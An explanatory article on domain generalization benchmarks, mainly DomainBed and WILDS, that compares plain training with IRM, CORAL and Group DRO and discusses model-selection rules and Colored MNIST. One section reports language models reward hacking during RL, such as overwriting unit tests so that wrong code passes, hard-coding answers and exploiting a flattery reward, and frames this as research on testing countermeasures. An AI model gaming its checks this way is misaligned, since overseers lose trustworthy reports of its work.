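# Domain generalization benchmarks and what they imply for testing reward-hacking countermeasures

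## Domains, held-out tests and the plain training baseline

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source absent from its training data. Researchers call each source a domain, which can be a hospital, a camera, a country or a drawing style. The baseline for every method is plain training, which pools all the data and minimizes the average error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reviewed a hundred articles from a decade of attempts to improve on this baseline. When they tuned nine methods equally, they found plain training hard to beat. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same in *WILDS*, using data from real hospitals, wildlife cameras and users.

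Developers of language models now face a similar problem. Models trained with automatic rewards learn to exploit flaws in those rewards, and a fix that works on the flaws developers know about may fail on flaws they haven't found.

### A tumour classifier in five hospitals

One of the ten datasets in WILDS concerns breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Koh and colleagues used 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands, on which pathologists had marked the tumours. They cut the slides into patches and trained a neural network to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supplied the training data, about 302,000 patches, and a fourth supplied data for tuning. The fifth, whose patches looked the most different, was the held-out domain, used only for the final test. Half of the patches in each part contain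 tumour, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

The network correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the three training hospitals, though these came from the same slides as the training patches. At the fifth hospital, it classified 70.3% correctly. The first figure is an in-distribution accuracy, because the test data come from the same domains as the training data, and the second is an out-of-distribution accuracy. Earlier work on similar slides attributed most of the variation between hospitals to staining, the dyeing that makes tissue visible under the microscope.

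A gap like this doesn't prove that the change of hospital lowered accuracy, since the fifth hospital's slides might simply be harder. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Standard deviations were 6 to 10 points over ten random seeds, but a twelve-point gain from a single local slide would be unlikely if the patches were difficult in themselves. For the same reason, they prefer, where the data allow it, to measure in-distribution accuracy on the test domain itself, using a model trained on some data from that domain. They give the example of wheat detectors, which do worse where the plants grow densely, so comparing a sparse region with a dense one would attribute to the shift a drop caused by density.

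Formally, a domain $d$ is a probability distribution $P_d$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and a dataset is a mixture of domains in certain proportions. In domain generalization, the training and test mixtures share no domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, but the proportions change, and researchers usually score the model by its accuracy on its worst group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an example of subpopulation shift by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network with plain training had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but 60.0% on its worst group.

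A rare group at least has some examples to which training can give more weight. An unseen hospital has none.

### What plain training minimizes, and what three rivals add

The technical name for plain training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Suppose there are $D$ training domains, with $n_d$ examples in domain $d$ and $n$ in total, and let the loss $\ell$ measure how wrong the model $f$ is on one example. ERM looks for

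$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell\big(f(x_i^d),\,y_i^d\big)\;=\;\min_f\ \sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{n_d}{n}\,R_d(f),$$

where $R_d(f)$ is the average loss within domain $d$. A patch counts the same whichever hospital it came from, so the domain labels play no part.

The standard worry about ERM is that it learns every correlation that lowers the training error, including accidental ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can cut its training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The three alternatives to ERM that appear most often in the benchmarks all use the domain labels to discourage such shortcuts, each in a different way.

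CORAL (short for correlation alignment) works on features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the final classifier. With $\mu_d$ for the mean of the features in domain $d$ and $C_d$ for their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the objective is, up to scaling constants,

$$\min_f\ \sum_{d}\frac{n_d}{n}R_d(f)+\lambda\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\|\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\|^2+\|C_d-C_{d'}\|_F^2\Big).$$

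CORAL adds a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for any difference between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. The original version, in Sun and Saenko's *Deep CORAL* (2016), matched only covariances and was meant for domain adaptation, where unlabelled data from the test domain are available during training. Sun and Saenko also explain that the error term is needed because the network could otherwise eliminate the penalty by mapping every image to the same point, which would make the features useless for classification.

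Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features to be distributed differently from one domain to the next, but aims for features on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every domain. That is awkward to optimize directly, since each domain adds its own inner optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical stand-in:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(R_d(f)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_d(w\cdot f)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big).$$

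The factor $w$ is a dummy that multiplies the model's output, and the gradient measures how quickly the error in domain $d$ would change as $w$ moved away from 1. IRM therefore adds a penalty whenever a different final classifier would give a lower error in some domain than the shared one does.

A toy problem from the same paper illustrates the idea. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone uses the coefficient 1 in both domains. From $X_2$ alone, the best coefficient is about 0.95 in one domain and 0.98 in the other, and that small disagreement is the only sign that $X_2$ is unsafe. Least squares on both inputs still puts more than nine tenths of the weight on $X_2$, because $X_2$ has less noise. If a new domain then fixes $X_2$ at a million, its predictions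 become absurd, while a model that uses $X_1$ alone is unaffected. CORAL wouldn't help here either, because the distribution of $X_1$, the input one wants to keep, differs between the domains, so matching distributions works against using it.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average by a maximum:

$$\min_f\ \max_{d}\ R_d(f).$$

Group DRO concentrates training on whichever domain currently has the highest error. The error on a mixture of domains is a weighted average of the errors on each domain, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Group DRO therefore protects against any change in the proportions of the training domains, which is subpopulation shift. It gives no guarantee for a new hospital whose data isn't a mixture of the training hospitals' data. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related point about the toy problem, where every weighting of the two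 training domains still leads to a large coefficient on $X_2$.

Group DRO also has a practical problem with large networks. They can fit their training data perfectly, and once the loss is near zero in every domain, the worst domain's loss is about the same as the average. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and Group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group under standard settings. When they raised the penalty on large weights to a thousand times its default, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. The choice of settings can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

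### Choosing a model without data from the test domain

Hyperparameters are settings that training doesn't learn, such as the learning rate, the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the length of training. Model selection is the rule for choosing them. A researcher trains many versions of a model with different hyperparameters, scores each one on validation data held out from training, and keeps the best. This is routine in ordinary supervised learning, because a random slice of the data resembles the eventual test data.

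In domain generalization no such slice exists. A model that classifies grass scores well on validation photographs from the same pastures, so a value of $\lambda$ large enough to make the model ignore the grass can lower its validation score. Even a separate validation domain may not be enough. In the tumour example, Koh and colleagues used the fourth hospital for selection and found that runs with identical hyperparameters but different random seeds had fairly similar scores there and widely varying scores at the fifth. Some of those networks did well at both hospitals, but the training and validation data gave no reliable way to identify them.

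Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that model selection is itself a learning problem that requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Many earlier papers didn't describe their selection rule, so their methods may have been tuned on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three rules that were in common use.

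With training-domain validation, the researcher sets aside part of each training domain, pools those parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the test domain looks much like the training domains.

Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn. With hospitals A, B and C, the researcher trains on A and B and evaluates on C, then does the same with B held out and with A held out, and averages the scores. The researcher then trains a final model on all three hospitals, using the hyperparameters with the best average. This method assumes that training and test domains are all drawn from one larger population of domains. It requires three training runs for every setting tried, and each run uses data from one hospital fewer than the final model does.

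Oracle selection picks the model that does best on labelled data from the test domain. This isn't a fair test, since at the limit one could train on those labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark, but they report oracle results separately, limiting each method to 20 hyperparameter settings and no early stopping. The validation hospital in WILDS fits none of the three model-selection rules, because it is neither a training domain nor the test domain.

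### Reward hacking and exploits nobody has listed

Much of the later training of language models uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the score usually comes from unit tests, short programs that run the code and check its output. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is computed instead of doing the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment where Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, can overwrite the tests that check its code so that a wrong program gets full marks. Such flaws can also occur outside test files, as in the paper's medical conversation environment, which partly rewards flattery.

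*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models using reinforcement learning with such a loophole and no protection. Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9% of cases, and the share of programming problems it solved in one attempt fell to 1.2%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 78.9% and 1.9%.

An exploit family is a group of hacks that use the same kind of flaw. Overwriting the tests is one family, and writing the expected answers into the program is another. A countermeasure is a change to training meant to reduce reward hacking, such as penalizing answers that a second language model, acting as judge, flags as hacks. The hack rate is the share of a model's responses that exploit the flaw.

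Published hack rates use different denominators, so comparing them takes care. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts cheating only among answers that pass the visible tests. If 40 of 100 answers pass and 20 of those cheat, its hack rate is 50%, while the rate over all answers is 20%. A hack rate also means little alone, since a model that writes neither working code nor hacks scores zero. *From Rebound to Remedy* therefore reports it with coding accuracy.

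Domain generalization raises the question of whether a countermeasure that works on familiar exploits, those used to train or tune it, also beats simple alternatives on held-out exploits. One simple alternative is the loophole-free baseline, which is the same reinforcement learning in an environment whose flaw has been repaired. *Steering RL Training* uses this baseline as its reference point. The terms correspond roughly as follows.

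| Domain generalization | Reward-hacking countermeasures |
| --- | --- |
| Domain | Exploit family |
| Held-out domain | Exploit family kept out of training and tuning |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | Hack rate on held-out exploits, together with the share of tasks solved |
| ERM | Reinforcement learning with no countermeasure, or the loophole-free baseline |
| Oracle selection | Tuning the countermeasure on the held-out exploits |

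Exploit families correspond only loosely to domains such as hospitals, because the hospital a slide came from is a fact, while researchers choose the boundaries between exploit families and choose them differently. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier scheme with six broad categories, including reward tampering and specification gaming. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses 26 exploit types across about 750 coding problems, and fine-tunes models on some of the types to see whether they then hack more on the rest. If two types are nearly identical, a countermeasure trained on one can pass a test on the other without having been tested on anything new.

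## DomainBed: nine methods compared under equal tuning

Hiding the test domain can't by itself explain why the gains over plain training disappeared, because researchers were already doing it long before 2020. *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* (2015) reports accuracy on rotated handwritten digits when one rotation angle at a time is left out of training. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested object recognition in a style absent from training. *MetaAlign* (2021) describes training on three PACS domains and testing on the fourth as common practice, and *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) describes the field's methods in general as holding out the test domain. Papers also compared their methods with plain training, which is the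 first competitor *MetaAlign* lists on PACS.

The field had no standard way to train and evaluate the methods, as Yu (2024) points out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. Between 2017 and 2019 the best published average on PACS rose from 69.2% to 84.5%, and a reader of those papers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better methods and how much from larger networks. Most work on PACS and on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, used an 18-layer image network called ResNet-18, while some groups had moved to the 50-layer ResNet-50. Papers also differed in their rules for selecting a model, and some didn't state a rule. One group suggested tuning on a separate dataset, another picked the model with the lowest training loss, including the penalty, and a third had a rule that worked only for its own method.

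A missing model-selection rule matters even when the test domain stays out of training. Suppose a researcher trains twenty versions of a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons, tests all twenty on sketches, and publishes the best score. The researcher has not trained on any sketches but has used their labels to choose which score to publish. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that readers may credit the method with differences that come from tuning.

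### From one hidden domain to one average

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote DomainBed, software that runs every method through the same procedure. They posted their paper in July 2020 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. Both versions use seven image datasets, but their numbers differ, so each number below is labeled with its version.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
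| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of correlation between a digit's colour and its label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 rotation angles of handwritten digits | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
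| Terra Incognita | 4 locations of wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from quick drawings to photographs | 586,575 | 345 |

The first version compares nine methods: ERM, CORAL, IRM, Group DRO and five others. Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains and blends their labels in the same proportion. MLDG splits the training domains into two groups, one to learn from and one to simulate a change of domain. Like CORAL, MMD penalizes differences between the domains' feature distributions, but it measures distance differently. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features and trains the first network to make that prediction fail. C-DANN does this separately within each class.

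In PACS, for example, the hidden domain might be sketches. DomainBed randomly splits each domain's images 80/20. It then draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for the method under test and trains a network with each one on the larger parts of the photographs, paintings and cartoons. Under training-domain validation, it keeps the network that scores best on the smaller parts of those three domains and reports its accuracy on the larger part of the sketches. Under oracle selection, it instead keeps the network that scores best on the smaller part of the sketches.

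Leave-one-domain-out validation is easy to confuse with the leave-one-domain-out *test* that the field already used. The test hides sketches from the whole procedure. Validation adds training runs on pairs of the three remaining domains, so that the researcher can tune on the domain left out of each run.

DomainBed then repeats this process with photographs, paintings and cartoons hidden in turn. A method's PACS score is the mean of the four accuracies, and its overall average is the mean of its scores on the seven datasets. Each dataset counts equally in that average, so PACS, with 9,991 images, has the same weight as DomainNet, with 586,575. Tuning starts afresh for each hidden domain, so ERM's PACS score comes from four searches, which may have selected four different learning rates.

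The tuning is equal because each method gets 20 random draws of its settings. ERM has no penalty to tune, but it gets the same search as the other methods over the ordinary settings: learning rate, batch size (how many images the network sees per step), and weight decay and dropout, which both limit overfitting. The other methods also search over their own settings, such as IRM's penalty weight, which can fall anywhere between 0.1 and 100,000.

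Random search adds luck to the comparison, because one method may happen to draw a better combination of hyperparameters than another. Papers often reported error bars from different random initializations with the hyperparameters already fixed, which leaves out this source of variation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ran the entire study three times, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, and report the mean and standard error. They trained 45,900 networks for the first version. Hiding each of the 31 domains once, with nine methods, 20 hyperparameter combinations and three repetitions, accounts for 16,740 of them. The rest were presumably the additional runs for leave-one-domain-out validation.

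DomainBed uses the same network and image preparation for every method. Outside the two digit datasets, it starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, and continues training it on the task. (ImageNet's overlap with the test domains is a separate problem.) DomainBed also augments the training images by randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring them and turning one in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of augmentation as removing features. A network trained on the same dog in varying tints learns not to depend on tint, which should raise its accuracy on the hidden domain if tint is what changes between domains.

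### The averages

These are the overall averages in the first version, in per cent, under the three selection rules.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
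| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. The largest lead was MMD's 0.9 points, under leave-one-domain-out validation. Under training-domain validation, the largest was CORAL's 0.2 points.

The averages hide larger differences on single datasets. Under training-domain validation, MMD was 2.1 points ahead of ERM on the wildlife camera dataset, with a standard error of 1.4, and Mixup was 1.5 points ahead on Office-Home. But none of the eight other methods beat ERM on all five non-digit datasets. IRM and Group DRO fell behind ERM mostly because of DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. Anyone recommending one of these methods for a new problem would have to know in advance that the problem resembled Office-Home more than DomainNet.

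The selection rule mattered more than the method. ERM's average varies by 5.1 points depending on the rule, from 63.8% to 68.9%, while the best and worst methods are 1.7 points apart under training-domain validation. Much of the drop under leave-one-domain-out validation comes from Colored MNIST, a dataset built to mislead, which the next section covers. Oracle selection raises ERM by 1.9 points, more than any method gained over ERM under equal rules. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test domain and ERM on the training domains could therefore report an improvement of about two points from a method that adds nothing.

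Many of the rivals behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight close to zero, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this in the ICLR version as the reason most of them can match it. Training-domain validation tends to favour such settings, because a strong penalty usually lowers accuracy on the training domains. A tie under this rule may therefore mean that the penalty doesn't help, or that the rule never selects a penalty strong enough to help. Oracle selection would select one if it helped on the test domain. Even with oracle selection, no rival was more than half a point ahead of ERM on average, though IRM gained a great deal on Colored MNIST alone.

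### ERM against the published record

The comparison above is between methods run in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM, tuned by training-domain validation, with the best scores reported in earlier papers.

| Dataset | Best published score, first version | ERM, first version | Best published score, ICLR version | ERM, ICLR version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
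| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 |

In the July 2020 version of the DomainBed paper, plain training (ERM) was ahead on all four datasets. By the ICLR version, a new method, representation self-challenging (RSC), had reported 87.8% on PACS, 2.3 points above ERM. The paper's claim was now about the average across the four datasets, which was 81.9% for ERM and 81.6% for the best competitor on each dataset.

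RSC repeatedly discards the features that most strongly drive the network's predictions, so that the network has to find others. The RSC paper reported 87.8% on PACS, but when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz added RSC to DomainBed, they got 85.2%, 0.3 points below ERM. Both used ResNet-50, so network size doesn't explain the drop, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't identify the cause. A difference in selection rules could produce a gap of that size. In their larger experiment on PACS, with 100 random hyperparameter combinations instead of 20, ERM reached 85.2% with training-domain validation and 88.0% with oracle selection, slightly above RSC's published score. This doesn't show that anyone chose RSC's settings on the test domain, but a published 87.8% without a comparable selection rule is weak evidence that RSC beats plain training.

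Other methods did better in DomainBed than in the papers that introduced them. MLDG's average on PACS rose from a published 70.0% to 84.9% in the ICLR version of DomainBed. SagNet, which scrambles the style of images while keeping their content, rose from 83.3% to 86.3%. Even RSC gained 1.7 points on VLCS and 2.4 on Office-Home. But plain training also improved to about the same level, so the advantage that each method had claimed over a weaker baseline mostly vanished.

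### Four suspected causes

In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that their baseline was strong for four reasons: the larger network, strong data augmentation, careful hyperparameter tuning, and, for Rotated MNIST, using all the digits. None of these was new on its own, but they thought they might be the first to combine them.

In the ICLR version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz test two of the four factors by training ERM with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on both raw and augmented images. The averages cover all seven datasets, but the two digit datasets use neither a ResNet nor augmentation, so their scores are the same in every average.

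| ERM with | Raw images | Augmented images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.0 | 66.6 |

The larger network raised accuracy by about 3.7 points and augmentation by about 0.5. On the five non-digit datasets alone, the gains were about 5 points and 0.7. The small effect of augmentation is an average of gains and losses. With ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on the wildlife cameras from 41.5% to 46.1% and on PACS from 83.2% to 85.5%, but lowered it by about a point each on VLCS and Office-Home. Both networks had also been pretrained on augmented ImageNet images, so they already had some of the benefit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz guess that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on unseen domains depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet itself.

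ERM's advantage over previously published results therefore depends heavily on the larger network. With ResNet-18 and augmentation, ERM scores 79.1% on PACS, and eleven of the published methods in the ICLR version's list score higher, some of them with ResNet-50. On Office-Home it scores 60.0%, while the best published score is 65.5%. The comparison inside DomainBed doesn't have this problem, because every method used the same network. However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the rival methods only with ResNet-50, except on the digit datasets, and a penalty that helps a small network may be redundant in a larger one.

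The effect of careful tuning is harder to isolate, because no experiment compares a tuned ERM with one at default settings. On PACS, trying 100 hyperparameter combinations instead of 20 did not help ERM under training-domain validation (85.2% against 85.5%), so 20 were already enough for that method. Accuracy did rise under leave-one-domain-out validation, from 83.0% to 84.4%, and under oracle selection, from 86.7% to 88.0%. More attempts with access to the test labels bring a higher score, so any report that uses those labels should state the number of attempts. A later project, ERM++, improved plain training a good deal further.

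The usual version of Rotated MNIST makes each domain by rotating the same 1,000 digits by a different angle. A network tested on digits turned by 30 degrees has therefore already seen those digits, with their labels, at 15 and 45 degrees. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count this as leaking test data, so they divided all 70,000 digits among the six angles instead. This removes the repeated digits, which makes the task harder, but also gives the network far more training data, which makes it easier. Their score of 98.0% doesn't separate the two effects.

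"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" states that its results don't refute the earlier papers. Some of the competing methods might improve on ERM if their authors applied the same techniques to them.

### What changed in the ICLR version

The ICLR version adds five methods, including RSC and SagNet, for a total of fourteen methods and 58,000 trained networks. Under training-domain validation, ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for CORAL, 67.2% for SagNet, 66.7% for Mixup and MLDG, 65.4% for IRM and 64.8% for Group DRO. With the number of runs performed, no method improved significantly on ERM in a t-test at the 5% level. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average.

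Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of the noise. ERM's average changed by 0.4 points between versions, twice CORAL's lead in the first. MMD fell from 66.8% to 63.3%, mainly because its accuracy on DomainNet dropped from 39.4% to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5. With only three repetitions, one bad run on the largest dataset can move a method from the middle of the ranking to the bottom.

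The headline finding is still that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. In the ICLR version's own results, however, CORAL averaged 65.0% under leave-one-domain-out validation, 1.8 points above ERM's 63.2%. The largest share of that lead comes from the wildlife camera images, where ERM reached only 34.4% at one location, with a standard error of 5.6, so the lead may not be stable.

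The one-point limit also depends on the choice of datasets. Under training-domain validation, nearly every method scores about 52% on Colored MNIST and 98% on Rotated MNIST, which pulls all the averages together. Without those two datasets, CORAL leads ERM by 1.3 points in the ICLR version and is ahead on each of the remaining five. In the first version, its lead on the same five is 0.3 points. CORAL probably helps a little, but its effect is far smaller than the effects of network size and selection rules, and smaller than the gains that papers in this field usually claimed.

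### Two recommendations and the limits of the result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make two recommendations. Anyone who proposes a method should also specify how to select its hyperparameters. Researchers who use oracle selection anyway, for instance to find out whether a promising method has any good settings, should label those results clearly and state how they limited access to the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves allowed 20 settings and no early stopping. They first tried restricting the size of the oracle validation set, but this made the results too variable to use. They also mention, but did not try, adding random noise to the accuracy that the researcher sees, so that checking it repeatedly reveals less.

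The ICLR version also discusses the limits of negative results. Experiments can show that a method failed to beat ERM under stated conditions, but they can't prove that it fails in general, so readers have to judge whether those conditions resemble the ones they care about. DomainBed's code is public, so a researcher who thinks the search range for a method was wrong can change it and rerun the comparison.

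Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also have doubts about the datasets. It isn't obvious that a network trained on photographs should be able to recognize cartoons, or that a digit has features that stay the same under every rotation. If the highest achievable accuracy on some hidden domains is low, all methods will score close to that limit, and we would learn little about the methods from a tie there. Nobody knows what those limits are. Someone who needed to classify cartoons would also do better to collect and label a few than to search for a method that works without them. As more realistic tests, they suggest medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities.

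## Invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST under three selection rules

In the first version of DomainBed, invariant risk minimization (IRM) was the only method that beat plain training by more than ten points on any dataset. It did so on Colored MNIST, and only under oracle selection, which uses labels from the test domain. IRM and Colored MNIST had both been introduced a year earlier in a single four-author paper. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who wrote DomainBed, also co-wrote that paper, so the doubts about IRM come partly from people who had proposed it.

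### A label that colour predicts better than shape

MNIST is a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image 0 if it showed a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it showed a digit from 5 to 9. They then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green to match its final label, but deliberately used the wrong colour for 10% of images in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain. A classifier that predicts the label from colour alone is therefore right 90% and 80% of the time in training, and 10% of the time at test.

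Without the flipped labels, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a network would have little reason to use colour. The flips reduce shape's accuracy to 75%, below colour's in both training domains. The only sign that colour is unreliable is that its accuracy differs between the two domains, while shape's does not. IRM should be able to use that difference, because it penalizes features whose best final classifier changes from one domain to the next.

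Over ten runs, plain training (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. No classifier that ignores colour can do better than 75%, and a network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on grey images got 73.0%. They don't say how they chose the penalty weight $\lambda$ for this experiment, but they report tuning it on one of the training domains in a separate experiment on synthetic data.

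### Why validation data favour colour

Suppose a researcher trains IRM with many values of $\lambda$, and each run produces either a pure colour classifier or a pure shape classifier. Real networks use some of both, but the accuracies in this simplified case show the problem.

| Classifier | First training domain | Second training domain | Validation average | Test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
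| Colour | 90 | 80 | 85 | 10 |
| Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Training-domain validation selects the colour classifier because it scores ten points higher than the shape classifier, but it then scores 65 points lower at test. More validation data wouldn't change the selection, because these are true accuracies, not noisy estimates. Using both features wouldn't help either. When colour and shape disagree, colour is more often right in both training domains, so the most accurate classifier on the validation data follows colour. Validation accuracy therefore falls as IRM's penalty becomes more effective at reducing reliance on colour.

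The scores that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report for each hidden domain agree with this arithmetic.

| Selection rule | Method | 90% domain hidden | 80% domain hidden | 10% domain hidden | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
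| | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle selection | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

Under training-domain validation, the 52% average combines two easy problems with one total failure. When the 90% domain is held out, the training domains are the 80% and 10% ones, and colour matches the label in only 45% of the pooled images. Colour is then nearly useless, so even ERM learns shape. The same happens when the 80% domain is held out. Only the 10% domain tests what the dataset was built to test, and on it both ERM and IRM classify by colour. Training-domain validation assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains, but the 10% domain reverses their strongest pattern, the link between colour and label.

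Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that all domains come from one larger population. With the 10% domain hidden, the researcher trains on the 90% domain and validates on the 80% domain, then swaps them. Predicting from colour gives an average validation accuracy of 85%, and predicting from shape gives 75%, as before. IRM has a further problem because its penalty compares training domains, and each validation run has only one.

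The rule also gives poor results on the two easy problems. When the 90% domain is hidden, a network trained on the 80% domain alone learns colour and scores about 10% on the 10% domain. A network trained on the 10% domain alone learns the reversed colours and scores about 20% on the 80% domain. These scores average 15%, while a network that has learned nothing scores about 50%. The rule therefore favours settings under which the network fails to learn, which probably explains why ERM and IRM both land between 46% and 50% in those columns. IRM's two-point lead on the average comes entirely from those columns, so it isn't evidence that IRM learned the shapes of the digits.

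MMD's 0.9-point lead over ERM in DomainBed's overall averages under this rule also comes from Colored MNIST, where MMD scored 42.6% and ERM scored 34.2%. That gap adds 1.2 points to MMD's lead in the seven-dataset average. MMD was slightly behind ERM on average across the other six datasets.

With oracle selection, IRM reaches 65.2% on the 10% domain, close to the 66.9% in the original paper. Oracle selection also raises ERM from 10% to 30%, with no change to the method. IRM's lead over ERM is therefore 35 points when both use oracle selection, compared with 50 in the original. The two papers used different networks, so tuning doesn't explain all of the difference.

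### What "incomplete" means for IRM

Colored MNIST shows why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method without a selection rule incomplete. IRM learns colour when $\lambda$ is near zero and shape when $\lambda$ is suitably large, so "IRM" doesn't refer to a particular classifier until someone specifies how to choose $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ amounts to choosing between colour and shape, which IRM was supposed to do.

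The original paper ends with a dialogue in which a student suggests using cross-validation to lower the penalty and fall back on ERM when the network has too little capacity. On Colored MNIST, ordinary cross-validation would lower the penalty even though it is needed there.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a better selection rule, which uses the training domains to build a validation set where colour doesn't predict the label. The method first trains a network to predict which domain an image came from, given the image and its label. On Colored MNIST the useful clue is colour, so the network's features come to encode it. Each validation image is then paired with another that has similar features and the opposite label. If the matching is perfect, a colour classifier gets exactly one image in each pair right and scores 50%,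 while a shape classifier still scores 75%. The rule therefore ranks the shape classifier above the colour classifier without using any data from the test domain.

Li and colleagues also run ERM on training batches balanced this way, and report 69.7% accuracy with the 10% domain hidden and 71.2% on average. They claim that balancing substantially improves existing methods too, but their headline result is for ERM, so it isn't evidence for IRM's penalty. Their approach assumes that any differences that remain between domains once the label is known are irrelevant to the task. Colored MNIST satisfies this by construction, but a real dataset may not. For example, one hospital may see patients at a later stage of disease, whose tumours look different.

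### Objections to the method itself

So far the problem has been finding the right $\lambda$, but IRM can fail even with infinite data and the penalty fully enforced, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, $X_1$ for shape and $X_2$ for colour, each of which equals the label $Y=\pm1$ with some probability. With the original percentages, IRM ignores colour, as its inventors hoped. When the correlation between colour and label reverses, ERM is wrong 90% of the time and has a squared loss of 0.985, against 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for a model that always outputs zero.

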